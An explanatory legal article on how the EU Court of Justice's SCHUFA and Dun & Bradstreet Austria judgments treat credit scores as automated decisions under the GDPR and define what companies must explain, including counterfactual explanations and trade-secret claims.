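# The EU Court of Justice on explaining automated decisions: SCHUFA and Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria

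## What does the GDPR say about automated decisions, and what was in dispute?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It limits the decisions about people that an organisation may leave entirely to a computer, and it entitles those people to some information about how the computer reached its result. For years it was unclear how much information they were owed, and by whom. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, now answer much of this question, and both arose from credit scoring. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German company that computed the score, settles when a score counts as an automated decision in itself. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settles what a company must then explain to the person scored, and what happens when the company invokes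 trade secrets.

### Bureau, lender and applicant

A credit bureau estimates the probability that a person will meet future payment commitments and sells this score to lenders and traders. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU described the assumption behind scoring, which is that the bureau can predict a person's behaviour from the past behaviour of a group with comparable characteristics. A score therefore depends partly on other people's behaviour, so someone who has never missed a payment can still score badly because people who resemble her, on whatever characteristics the model uses, have missed theirs.

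The bureau does not lend money and has no contract with the consumer. The bank or telephone company that buys the score decides on the application, but generally does not know how the bureau calculated it. Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), pointed out that some lenders treat the score as one factor among several, some look at nothing else, and many consider other factors but automatically reject anyone below a cut-off. A cut-off makes it hard to say whether the lender or the bureau makes the decision.

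After a lender turned down OQ, the claimant in the German case, she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that heard her case recognised that this could leave applicants with no explanation, because the bureau would not owe one if it made no decision, and the lender would not have the information to give one. The problem also affects small transactions. In the Austrian case, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month.

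### What the articles provide

The GDPR places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and gives rights to the data subject, the person the data is about. A supervisory authority in each country or region enforces these rules. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as reliability or economic situation. The GDPR does not forbid profiling as such, but Article 22 sets stricter rules that apply only when there is a decision.

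Article 22(1) gives a data subject the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The right therefore applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and its effects are serious enough. A decision that meets these three conditions is an automated decision. The preamble to the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article is worded as a right, but in SCHUFA the Court of Justice of the EU read it as a prohibition, which binds the controller whether or not anyone invokes it.

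Article 22(2) contains three exceptions. A controller may take an automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject;
- EU or national law authorises it and also lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the data subject has explicitly consented.

When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the data subject at least the right to have a person at the controller intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards. Article 22(4) adds tighter limits on the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

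The contract exception may become wider. In 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), would allow automation to count as necessary for a contract even where a person could have taken the decision. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on changes to data protection law on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had no position four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), so the existing articles remained in force.

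The regulation sets out the duty to inform separately, in three provisions that share the same wording. The controller must disclose that automated decision-making exists and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the data subject. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data from the data subject, and Article 14(2)(g) applies when it obtains data elsewhere, as credit bureaus mostly do. Both require the controller to provide the information without being asked. Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject a right to it on request. Article 12(1) requires the information to be intelligible and in plain language.

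All three provisions refer back to Article 22 and require this information "at least in those cases". The duty is therefore certain only where there is an automated decision, so it mattered a great deal whether a bureau's score counts as one.

None of these articles mentions an explanation of the individual decision. That appears only in recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs of the preamble. The recital repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) almost word for word and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but are not binding by themselves.

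### The dispute of 2017

Scholars were arguing over this gap before the GDPR applied. In 2016, the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the new law would create a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions, and the press took up the phrase. Their short legal argument relied on recital 71 in the original version of their paper and on Articles 13 and 14 in a later version.

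The best-known denial of a right to explanation under the GDPR came in 2017 from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished two kinds of explanation. A bureau can explain how its system works in general, such as what kinds of data it considers, how it sorts people and what lenders use the scores for. It can also explain one applicant's result by giving her score, the data that counted in her case and the weight of each item. Before a decision, only the general explanation is possible; afterwards, the bureau could give either. Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR guarantees only the general explanation, and they called this a "right to be informed".

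They examined each possible legal basis in turn. Article 22(3) does not include explanation in its list of minimum safeguards. They considered the list unambiguous, so they saw nothing for recital 71 to clarify, and they quoted a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may cast light on a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The drafting history also supported their reading. The European Parliament had proposed a right to an explanation in the article itself, the Council had suggested putting it in the preamble, and the final text followed the Council.

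On this view, Articles 13 and 14 could not fill the gap, because they require notice when the controller collects the data, before it has made any decision. Wachter and colleagues found Article 15 harder to rule out, because a data subject can ask for access at any time, including the day after a refusal. They admitted that the wording alone could not settle the question. But they noted that Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words as the notice provisions, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They argued that it would be odd to make a controller predict the consequences of a decision it had already taken.

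They found support in practice under the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive. In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in an earlier SCHUFA case that a data subject could learn which data and features went into her score, but not their weights, the formula or the comparison groups. The court also found no automated decision, because the score had only helped to prepare a decision that a human then made. Austrian practice was less settled. In one case Austria's data protection commission accepted that the criteria and their weights could fall within the right of access, subject to a case-by-case check for trade secrets.

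Selbst and Powles replied in the same journal later that year, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They conceded that the right cannot be derived from Article 22 alone and that recital 71 is not binding. They located the right in Articles 13 to 15, and above all in the word "meaningful". The 1995 directive had promised only "knowledge of the logic involved", and Selbst and Powles complained that their opponents never asked what the legislature had added with the new word. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training, and that the test is what she can do with it. On their reading, she must understand a decision well enough to contest it under Article 22(3), and she should also be able to tell, for instance, whether she has a claim for discrimination.

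Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a result. Most models are deterministic, so the same data always produce the same output. Suppose a credit bureau starts everyone at 100 points and deducts 20 for each unpaid bill and 5 for each change of address. An applicant who knows these rules, and knows that she has one unpaid bill and has moved twice, can work out that her score is 70 and why, even before the bureau calculates it. Wachter and colleagues had accepted that this was possible for simple models that the controller fully discloses, but Selbst and Powles thought it was possible for any model that can be explained at all.

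Selbst and Powles thought the drafting history proved little. Negotiators drop proposals for many reasons, and they may have left explanation out of Article 22 because Articles 12 to 15 already covered it. The German and Austrian material concerned a law that the GDPR was about to replace.

The argument from determinism is weaker than it looks, because it requires complete disclosure, which bureaus resist. If the applicant were told only that the bureau considers unpaid bills and changes of address, she would know something about the system but almost nothing about her 70 points. Selbst and Powles replied that such a bare list is not "meaningful", since she can do little with it. But then their case depends mostly on how one reads that word, and very little on how the models work. Official guidance did not settle the question. In October 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of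 Europe's data protection authorities, wrote in draft guidelines that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how and on what basis it was made. But it also wrote that Article 15 provides for a broader kind of oversight and does not entitle anyone to an explanation of a particular decision. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the dispute in 2025, when it derived a right to an explanation from Article 15(1)(h).

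The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accepted that a controller has to explain something about its system, and both tied the firm duty to do so to Article 22. Wachter and colleagues warned that controllers could easily escape this duty if even nominal human involvement means that a decision is no longer "solely" automated. Selbst and Powles doubted that reading because it would leave the provisions with almost no purpose, but they set the question aside. When a bank refuses someone because of a credit bureau's score, whether the decision was "solely" automated has to be settled before what "meaningful" means.

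### How the questions reached the Court of Justice

Both cases came to the Court of Justice as requests for a preliminary ruling. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a national court that is unsure what a rule of EU law means can pause its case and ask the Court. The Court interprets the rule but does not try the case. The national court decides whether it needs a ruling, establishes the facts, and applies the Court's answer to the parties.

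The Court of Justice presumes that questions referred by a national court are relevant. It may refuse to answer only if the questions plainly have nothing to do with the dispute, the problem is hypothetical, or the Court lacks the material to give a useful answer. SCHUFA tried to stop OQ's case at this stage, arguing among other things that it had already given her enough information and erased the score. The Court rejected the objection.

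The Court of Justice works from the facts as the national court reports them, which affects how far each judgment reaches. In SCHUFA, the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, and the Court of Justice relied on that finding without testing it.

The Wiesbaden court sent its questions in the SCHUFA case to the Court of Justice of the EU in October 2021, and the Administrative Court in Vienna sent the Dun & Bradstreet case in February 2022. The President of the Court of Justice suspended the Austrian case that December to wait for the SCHUFA judgment. After that judgment, the Court of Justice asked the Vienna court whether it still wanted a ruling. The Vienna court replied in January 2024 that it did, because the SCHUFA judgment had not answered its questions.

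## When does a credit score count as an automated decision?

After SCHUFA, a credit score counts as an automated decision by the credit bureau itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice reached this result by reading "decision" broadly and relying on a German court's findings about how banks treat low scores.

### OQ's complaint

OQ complained to the Hesse data protection authority in October 2018 after SCHUFA refused to disclose the factors behind her score and their weights, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). She asked the authority to order SCHUFA to disclose the information and erase entries that she said were wrong. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020, saying no one had shown that SCHUFA had breached Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, the national rule on scoring.

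OQ challenged that rejection before the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, so the defendant was the state of Hesse and SCHUFA was only an intervener. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether computing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it, a phrase that now defines the test.

Before the judges ruled, the case went to an advocate general, a member of the Court who gives an independent, non-binding opinion. In *Conclusions de l’avocat général M. Priit Pikamäe*, Advocate General Pikamäe (2023) advised that a score can be a decision. The judges followed him on most points, but they were less demanding about reliance on the score and more cautious about German law.

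### The three conditions

The Court took the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn, and all of them must be met (paragraph 43).

The GDPR does not define "decision". In paragraphs 44 to 46, the Court read the word broadly because the article covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that a decision can include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The Hesse authority had argued for a narrower meaning, by analogy with the formal decisions of EU institutions. Pikamäe rejected the analogy. He accepted that a decision, unlike a recommendation, must be binding to some degree, but he saw no reason to limit the concept to dealings between state and citizen, since a private bank's view of someone's solvency can restrict her freedom just as seriously.

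The Court dealt with automation only in paragraph 47 of the SCHUFA judgment. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described the score as automated in its question. The Court chose to look for automation in how the score was made, so it did not have to decide whether a human at the bank had played a real part in the refusal.

The Court considers the lender's reliance on the score only when it discusses the decision's effects, in paragraphs 48 to 50. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" where the score is too low, and the Court concluded that such a score at least affects the applicant significantly. It held that computing a score is itself a decision where the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit. Genicot observed in Verfassungsblog that the Court seems to have swapped two conditions,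 since one would expect it to discuss the lender's reliance when asking whether the score was a decision. The order matters little to the outcome, but it explains why paragraphs 44 to 46, read alone, seem to cover every score.

### The gap in protection

The Court then supported this reading by considering the consequences of rejecting it. If the score were only a preparatory step and the lender alone took the decision, the bureau would escape the limits and safeguards of Article 22, even though its automated processing caused the harm (paragraphs 61 and 62). The applicant would also get no explanation from either company, as the Wiesbaden court had feared (paragraph 63).

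Pikamäe also argued that normally only the bureau can correct or erase data that are wrong or that it processed unlawfully. A lender that knows nothing about how a score was calculated cannot properly review it when an applicant contests the refusal. Because many lenders may use the same score, he thought it most effective to let people assert their rights against the bureau.

The Court could have closed this gap in another way. The words "at least" in Article 15(1)(h) can be read to require an explanation of profiling that falls outside Article 22 too. National courts have disagreed on whether the duty extends that far, according to a survey of the case law cited in Mike (2026), *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*. This reading would have given OQ her explanation without bringing credit scoring under Article 22's prohibition, but it would not have given her that article's other safeguards,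 such as the right to have a person at the bureau review her case.

The Court held in paragraph 73 that a credit bureau carries out "automated individual decision-making" under Article 22(1) when it automatically establishes, from personal data, a probability value about a person's ability to meet payment commitments, if a third party receives that value and "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. The holding therefore covers cancelling an existing contract as well as refusing a new one. Pikamäe had proposed almost the same test, but also required that the third party consistently rely on the score. The Court left this requirement out, which may help an applicant who can show how the lender treated her but not how it treats other people.

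### A prohibition in search of an exception

The Court read Article 22(1) as a prohibition (paragraph 52), rejecting the view of a minority of scholars that it is a right with no effect until someone asserts it. Mike considers that debate closed, and adds that the minority view would have left the people least able to assert the right responsible for doing so. Under the Court's reading, a bureau whose customers draw strongly on its scores needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) from the start (paragraph 64), even if nobody objects.

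The Wiesbaden court had focused on the exception for decisions that national law authorises, and Paragraph 31 was the only German provision it thought might qualify. It permits the use of a score to decide on a contract only if, among other things, the data are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and are not only address data. Unpaid debts may count only in listed situations, for example where a court has established the debt in a final judgment or the debtor has expressly acknowledged it.

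The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because Paragraph 31 regulates the *use* of a score, while the bureau needs authorisation to *create* one. Pikamäe agreed. He also noted that Paragraph 31 does not distinguish between automated and human decisions, so it does not appear to have been written to authorise automated ones. He found no basis for Paragraph 31 in Article 6 either, which lists the grounds for processing personal data. Member states may add detail to that list where processing fulfils a legal obligation or a public task, and in his view commercial scoring did neither.

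The judges left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Paragraph 31 is compatible with EU law, but the conditions they set are hard to meet. An authorising law must oblige the controller to use sound statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. It must also give people at least the right to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision (paragraph 66 of the judgment). Paragraph 31 grants none of those three rights. The law must also respect the GDPR's general principles and grounds for processing, and it may not fix in advance the balance between the bureau's interests and the consumer's (paragraphs 68 to 70). If Paragraph 31 was incompatible with EU law, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and would automatically infringe the prohibition. OQ had asked for an explanation and some deletions,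 but her case put in doubt whether SCHUFA could lawfully produce such scores at all. In November 2025, the Wiesbaden court found that SCHUFA had violated her right of access, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

### Objections to the test

The Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. "Almost all cases" is enough, but the Court left open whether half would be. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, wrote within two weeks of the ruling that it was still unclear when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it. The wording also differs between languages. German, the language of the case, has *maßgeblich*, and the French version of the question has *de manière déterminante*. Both are closer to "decisively" than to the English "strongly", although the English text also refers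 to a "determining role" in paragraph 50. A lender that gives a score much weight but often overrides it would meet the "strongly" test more easily than the German or French one.

The best defence of the open wording is that reliance is a question of fact. Pikamäe argued that it depends on each lender's internal rules and practices, and that national courts are best placed to examine these. A fixed percentage would also be easy to evade, since a lender could approve just enough low-scoring applicants to stay under it. But applicants cannot see a lender's internal rules, so a flexible test does little for them unless the law also makes reliance easier to prove. The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, the federation of German consumer organisations, wants a statute to state that scores are in principle decisive for the companies that use them. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*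 that Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since gone some way in that direction by accepting a short time between score and refusal as evidence of reliance.

The test also makes the bureau's duties depend on how other companies use its scores, so the same score can be an automated decision when one bank buys it but only information when another does. Genicot pointed out in Verfassungsblog that this is hard to reconcile with the notice duties in Articles 13 and 14, which a bureau has to fulfil before it knows how anyone will use the score. Employers and insurers also use credit scores and may weigh them differently from banks. Genicot suggested treating every bureau score as a decision and pointed to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires bureaus to disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

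In the Court's defence, a bureau sells its scores under contract, so it can ask customers how they use the scores or make an answer a condition of sale. When a rejected applicant requests access, the lender has already acted, and the bureau can find out how the lender used the score. Advance notice is a more serious difficulty. A cautious bureau can solve it only by assuming that some customer will rely strongly on each score, which in practice comes close to Genicot's proposal.

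The Wiesbaden court's account of how much banks rely on credit scores, as Pikamäe quoted it, contained no figures. It referred to the experience of supervisory authorities and described consumer lending in general, without singling out the bank that had refused OQ. Under the preliminary ruling procedure, the Court of Justice had to work from this account, so its judgment does not establish that every SCHUFA score is an automated decision. A bureau can still argue in the next case that the lender decided on other grounds.

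### One score, three lenders

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021), published two years before the judgment, examines how Article 22 applies when a decision passes through several stages, some automated and some human. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could interpret the article clearly, fairly and consistently in many realistic situations. They worried, among other things, that nobody could say at which stage the decision takes place, and that attention to the last stage would distract from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt's 2022 review of the paper in Jotwell linked this gap in protection to the SCHUFA case, which was then pending. The Court has answered those two worries by accepting that the decision can take place at an earlier stage, with the bureau. Other problems that Binns and Veale raised remain. Suppose, for example, that a bureau gives an applicant a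 score of 88% and sends it to three lenders.

Suppose a lender's software rejects every applicant who scores below 90%. The score determines the outcome for those applicants, so the bureau has taken an automated decision. The lender's own refusal is very probably one too, because it matches recital 71's example of an automatically refused online credit application. In paragraph 63, however, the Court only assumed this for the sake of argument. The lender cannot avoid this conclusion by pointing out that employees examine everyone above the cut-off. Binns and Veale had warned about this kind of selective automation, in which a process has adequate human input overall but some people receive none.

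An applicant who scores 93% is harder to classify. She passes the cut-off, but an employee then refuses her because her income is too low. The score could have excluded her but did not. Binns and Veale asked whether a potential effect can count as significant, or only one that occurs. The holding concerns a lender's reliance on the score in dealing with "that person", which suggests that the effect must occur. But the finding behind it concerned the general practice of banks. If only actual effects count, two people scored by the same bureau on the same day with the same model can have different rights against it, depending on whether the score led to their refusal.

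**A lender whose staff nearly always follow the score.** An employee reviews every file, but the staff reject 990 of 1,000 applicants who score below 90%. This is close to what the Wiesbaden court described, where human intervention was possible in principle but the score normally determined the result. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that companies had assumed until the ruling that Article 22 did not apply if a human took the last step. The bureau can no longer rely on that assumption. Pikamäe thought human participation irrelevant if it cannot break the causal link between the score and the outcome, and Mike treats review as rubber-stamping when the reviewers have no criteria for interpreting the result or no authority to depart from it.

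A high rate of agreement does not prove that employees approved the score without considering the file. They may have studied income, debts and collateral and reached the same conclusion as the model because the model is good. On Pikamäe's approach, this lender would probably fall outside the test, since he looked for rules and practices that generally leave staff no room for manoeuvre. On the Court's wording, the lender falls within the test, because "in almost all cases" describes only the outcomes. To distinguish the two situations, a court will have to ask what information the employees had, how long they spent on a file, and what happened in the ten cases where they disagreed with the score.

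If a lender's software awards up to 100 points and the bureau's score can contribute at most five, the lender does not draw strongly on the score, so the bureau has not taken an automated decision. The lender has taken one if its software refuses the applicant without human involvement, and it must then explain the logic to her. But it can explain only 95 of the points, because it does not know how the bureau calculated the score behind the other five. This leaves a smaller version of the gap that the Court set out to close. The gap can still matter, since an applicant who misses the pass mark by two points may have lost the loan because of the score.

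If an employee of this lender genuinely weighs the file instead, neither company has made an automated decision, and Article 22 does not apply. As Hildebrandt noted in Jotwell, the GDPR's general protections cover all processing of personal data, so both companies still need a legal basis and must follow the general principles and the ordinary transparency duties. The applicant can obtain her data and have errors corrected, but she has no assured right to learn how the bureau calculated the 88% from them.

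## What must a company explain, and can it plead trade secrets?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that a company that makes an automated decision about someone must explain, in terms a layperson can follow, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The company may not refuse because its method is complicated. If it invokes a trade secret, an authority or court decides how much the person may learn. The Court left open how anyone can check whether an explanation is true.

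### CK's telephone contract

The mobile operator that refused CK a contract at €10 a month relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit bureau then called Bisnode. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic involved. The bureau went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

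On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the bureau had infringed Article 15(1)(h), because it had neither given CK meaningful information nor properly explained why it could not. The ruling became final but did not specify what the bureau had to disclose. The bureau disclosed nothing more, and when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the bureau had already done enough. She challenged that reply before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the bureau owed her. The expert's minimum list was:

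- the personal data that the bureau had used to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the bureau had assigned to CK for each factor; and
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so the bureau was to add a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. According to Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the list was to cover at least 25 comparable people, without anonymising them. The Vienna court saw that this would infringe those people's own data protection rights and asked the Court of Justice how to proceed.

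### What the Court required

The Court began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ between the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words meaning "useful", the Romanian uses one meaning "relevant", and the English and German words can refer to both the intelligibility and the value of the information. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both relevant and easy to understand.

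The Court also reasoned from the purpose of Article 15(1)(h), which is mainly to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision (paragraphs 55 and 56). They cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result (paragraph 57), which ended the dispute of 2017. The right applies only if there was an automated decision, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), requires a finding that a specific one took place.

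The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough (paragraph 59). A company with a complex model still owes an explanation (paragraph 61). The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the company used them.

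On the contradiction in CK's case, the Court said that if the bureau had sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed her, she could obtain the real one through her right of access. The bureau would also have to explain why the two differed and how it had produced the real one (paragraphs 64 and 65).

Richard de la Tour had proposed a more demanding standard. He wanted the company to describe its method, its criteria and their weighting in enough detail for the person to verify that they led to her result. The Court adopted much of his reasoning, including the right to an explanation, but its answer mentions neither weighting nor verification. According to a commentary on his opinion published by AlgoSoc (2024), an explanation of a complex model may not be able to be both simple and objectively verifiable, and his test might push companies towards simpler models. The Court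 avoided that conflict by dropping the verification requirement, but this makes false explanations harder to detect.

### Four ways to explain one score

Suppose a bureau adds up points for four factors, and a telephone company automatically rejects anyone with fewer than 70 points out of 100.

| Factor | Fewest points | Middle | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | under 25: 5 | 25 to 39: 10 | 40 or over: 20 |
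| Time at current address | under 2 years: 5 | 2 to 5 years: 15 | over 5 years: 20 |
| Credit applications in the past year | 4 or more: 0 | 2 or 3: 10 | 0 or 1: 20 |
| Unpaid debts on record | 2 or more: 0 | 1: 15 | none: 40 |

An applicant is 30, moved a year ago, has applied for credit three times in the past year and has no unpaid debts. She scores 10 + 5 + 10 + 40 = 65, five points short of the 70 she needs.

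If the bureau told her only which categories of data it considers (age, address history, credit applications and debts), that would not be enough, because she would learn nothing about how it arrived at 65. Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers that a general description would probably not suffice and that the information must relate to the individual case.

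If the bureau instead sent her the full formula, which here is the whole table, she could check every point herself. Paragraph 59 rules out the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", but this formula is not complex, so the table with a sentence of explanation would probably comply. A formula with hundreds of variables would not comply by itself. In *Explaining credit scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) criticised the Court for denying access to the formula on the ground that consumers would not understand it. They argued that an expert could examine it for them. But the Court held only that a formula is not a sufficient explanation and that the GDPR does not necessarily require full disclosure. It did not forbid national courts to order it. Even so, a bureau that wants to keep its formula secret can now cite the judgment.

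An explanation that gives the main factors and their weights would fit the judgment best, provided that the bureau applies them to her case. From the general weights alone (40% for debts and 20% for each of the other factors), she could not work out why she got 65. If she learns that she received 10 of 20 points for age, 5 of 20 for her address, 10 of 20 for credit applications and all 40 for debts, she can see where she lost points. If she had applied for credit only once, the 10 points lost for applications would also give her reason to ask how many the bureau had counted.

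Finally, the bureau could give her a counterfactual by telling her that she would have scored 75 with one credit application instead of three. In paragraph 62, the Court held that the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The paragraph only gives the Vienna court an option, although Langenbucher and Bauer take it to be the Court's solution. It also concerns only whether the information is clear, not whether it is complete. A single counterfactual about credit applications does not even reveal that the bureau used her age, so on its own it hardly satisfies paragraph 61.

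The bureau may also not know that the telephone company's cut-off is 70. If so, it can tell the applicant what would have raised her score to 75, but not whether that would have got her the contract. This is probably enough to meet the bureau's own duty, since the Court gave a credit profile as an example of a "result". Langenbucher and Bauer point out that if the operator in CK's case used a cut-off, that was a separate automated decision and not part of the case. The applicant would have to ask the telephone company about its cut-off.

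### Can a counterfactual be enough?

The idea of using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people they affect goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In its example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have received it with £45,000. Although Wachter and Mittelstadt still denied that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, the paper proposed that companies give counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. A company can do this without describing the inside of its model, which may contain millions of variables and which it may want to keep secret.

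To find a counterfactual, the company searches for data that are as close as possible to the applicant's but would reach the cut-off. The result depends on what counts as close. The applicant with 65 points would have reached the cut-off of 75 with two fewer credit applications, with one more year at her address, or at the age of 40. Nothing in the model determines whether one year at an address is a smaller change than two credit applications.

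Wachter and colleagues recognised this and recommended giving people several different counterfactuals. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, show why the choice of counterfactual matters. Someone who wants a better result next time needs to know what she can change, such as her credit applications. But to contest the decision, she needs to know whether it depended on something the company should not have used, which is often something she cannot change, such as her age or ethnic origin. One counterfactual can rarely serve both purposes. The Court tied the explanation to the right to contest, so advice to apply for less credit may not be enough.

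The company also chooses which factors to mention in its explanation. In the example, the bureau could mention the applicant's address but leave out her age, which might prompt a discrimination complaint if mentioned. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking". Langenbucher and Bauer add that outsiders can hardly detect it without access to the model, and they want a neutral body to examine the model and produce standardised explanations. Huang and Grote would let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The applicant could then ask about her age directly, but she might still miss a problem, because the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of suspect characteristics.

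Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find mistakes in the data. Suppose the applicant had applied for credit only once, but the bureau had recorded three applications by mistake. It would still be true that, under the model, another year at her address would have given her 75 points, but this would not reveal the error that lost her the contract. To find the error, she would have to request her data, as a separate part of Article 15 allows (paragraph 63 of the judgment).

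With a machine-learned model, even a correct counterfactual can mislead. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and told to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money. With a complex model, both assumptions can be wrong, and she cannot tell whether they are. Günther and colleagues propose adding a card that states the limits of the advice. In one example, based on German credit data, the card states that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would be enough as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but that a change of job could alter the result.

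### Does the explanation match the model?

If a company computes a counterfactual by running its real model on altered data, the result is true of that model, even if it is selective. Explanations of which factors mattered most are more likely to be wrong. In the points table, each factor's weight is part of the score. In a machine-learned model, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so companies estimate its influence afterwards. A common method, SHAP, gives each item of data a number for how much it mattered to the result. Günther and colleagues warn that these numbers can be unstable for complex models and then reveal little about how the model behaves.

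The Court requires companies to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", and it told Dun & Bradstreet to explain the real profile if that differed from the one CK had seen. An explanation that misdescribes the model therefore breaches Article 15(1)(h). Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, goes too far as a matter of law when he concludes that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations of black-box models are approximations, and notes that different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same model. His criticism is stronger as a point about proof, because the company produces the explanation and the applicant usually has nothing to compare it with.

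Metikoš would prefer companies making high-stakes decisions to use models simple enough to explain directly. The Court did not require this, but since complexity is no excuse, a bureau that chooses a model it cannot describe accurately bears the legal risk.

### Who decides what is secret?

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its algorithm was a trade secret, meaning information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and reasonably protected. Austrian case law supported that classification. The preamble to the EU's trade secrets directive states that the directive should not affect people's right of access to their data, which could suggest that access always prevails. But recital 63 of the GDPR states that access should not adversely affect trade secrets, though this must not lead to a refusal of all information. The Court therefore required a balance between access and trade secrets (paragraphs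 68 to 72).

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the allegedly protected information to the competent supervisory authority or court. The authority or court, rather than the company, then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much of it the person may receive (paragraphs 74 and 76). The Court based this on an earlier judgment about personal data in court proceedings that allows a judge to examine the material first and then release all or part of it to the other side.

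Paragraph 4(6) of the Austrian Data Protection Act excluded access "as a rule" where it would compromise a business or trade secret of the company or a third party. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) precludes such a rule because, as it had said in SCHUFA, a member state may not decide in advance how the competing interests balance (paragraph 75). The Datenschutzbehörde, Austria's data protection authority, told the industry that it would apply the judgment at once. It added that companies pleading secrecy might have to submit the material to it, and that it could fine those that breached their duty to inform or to cooperate.

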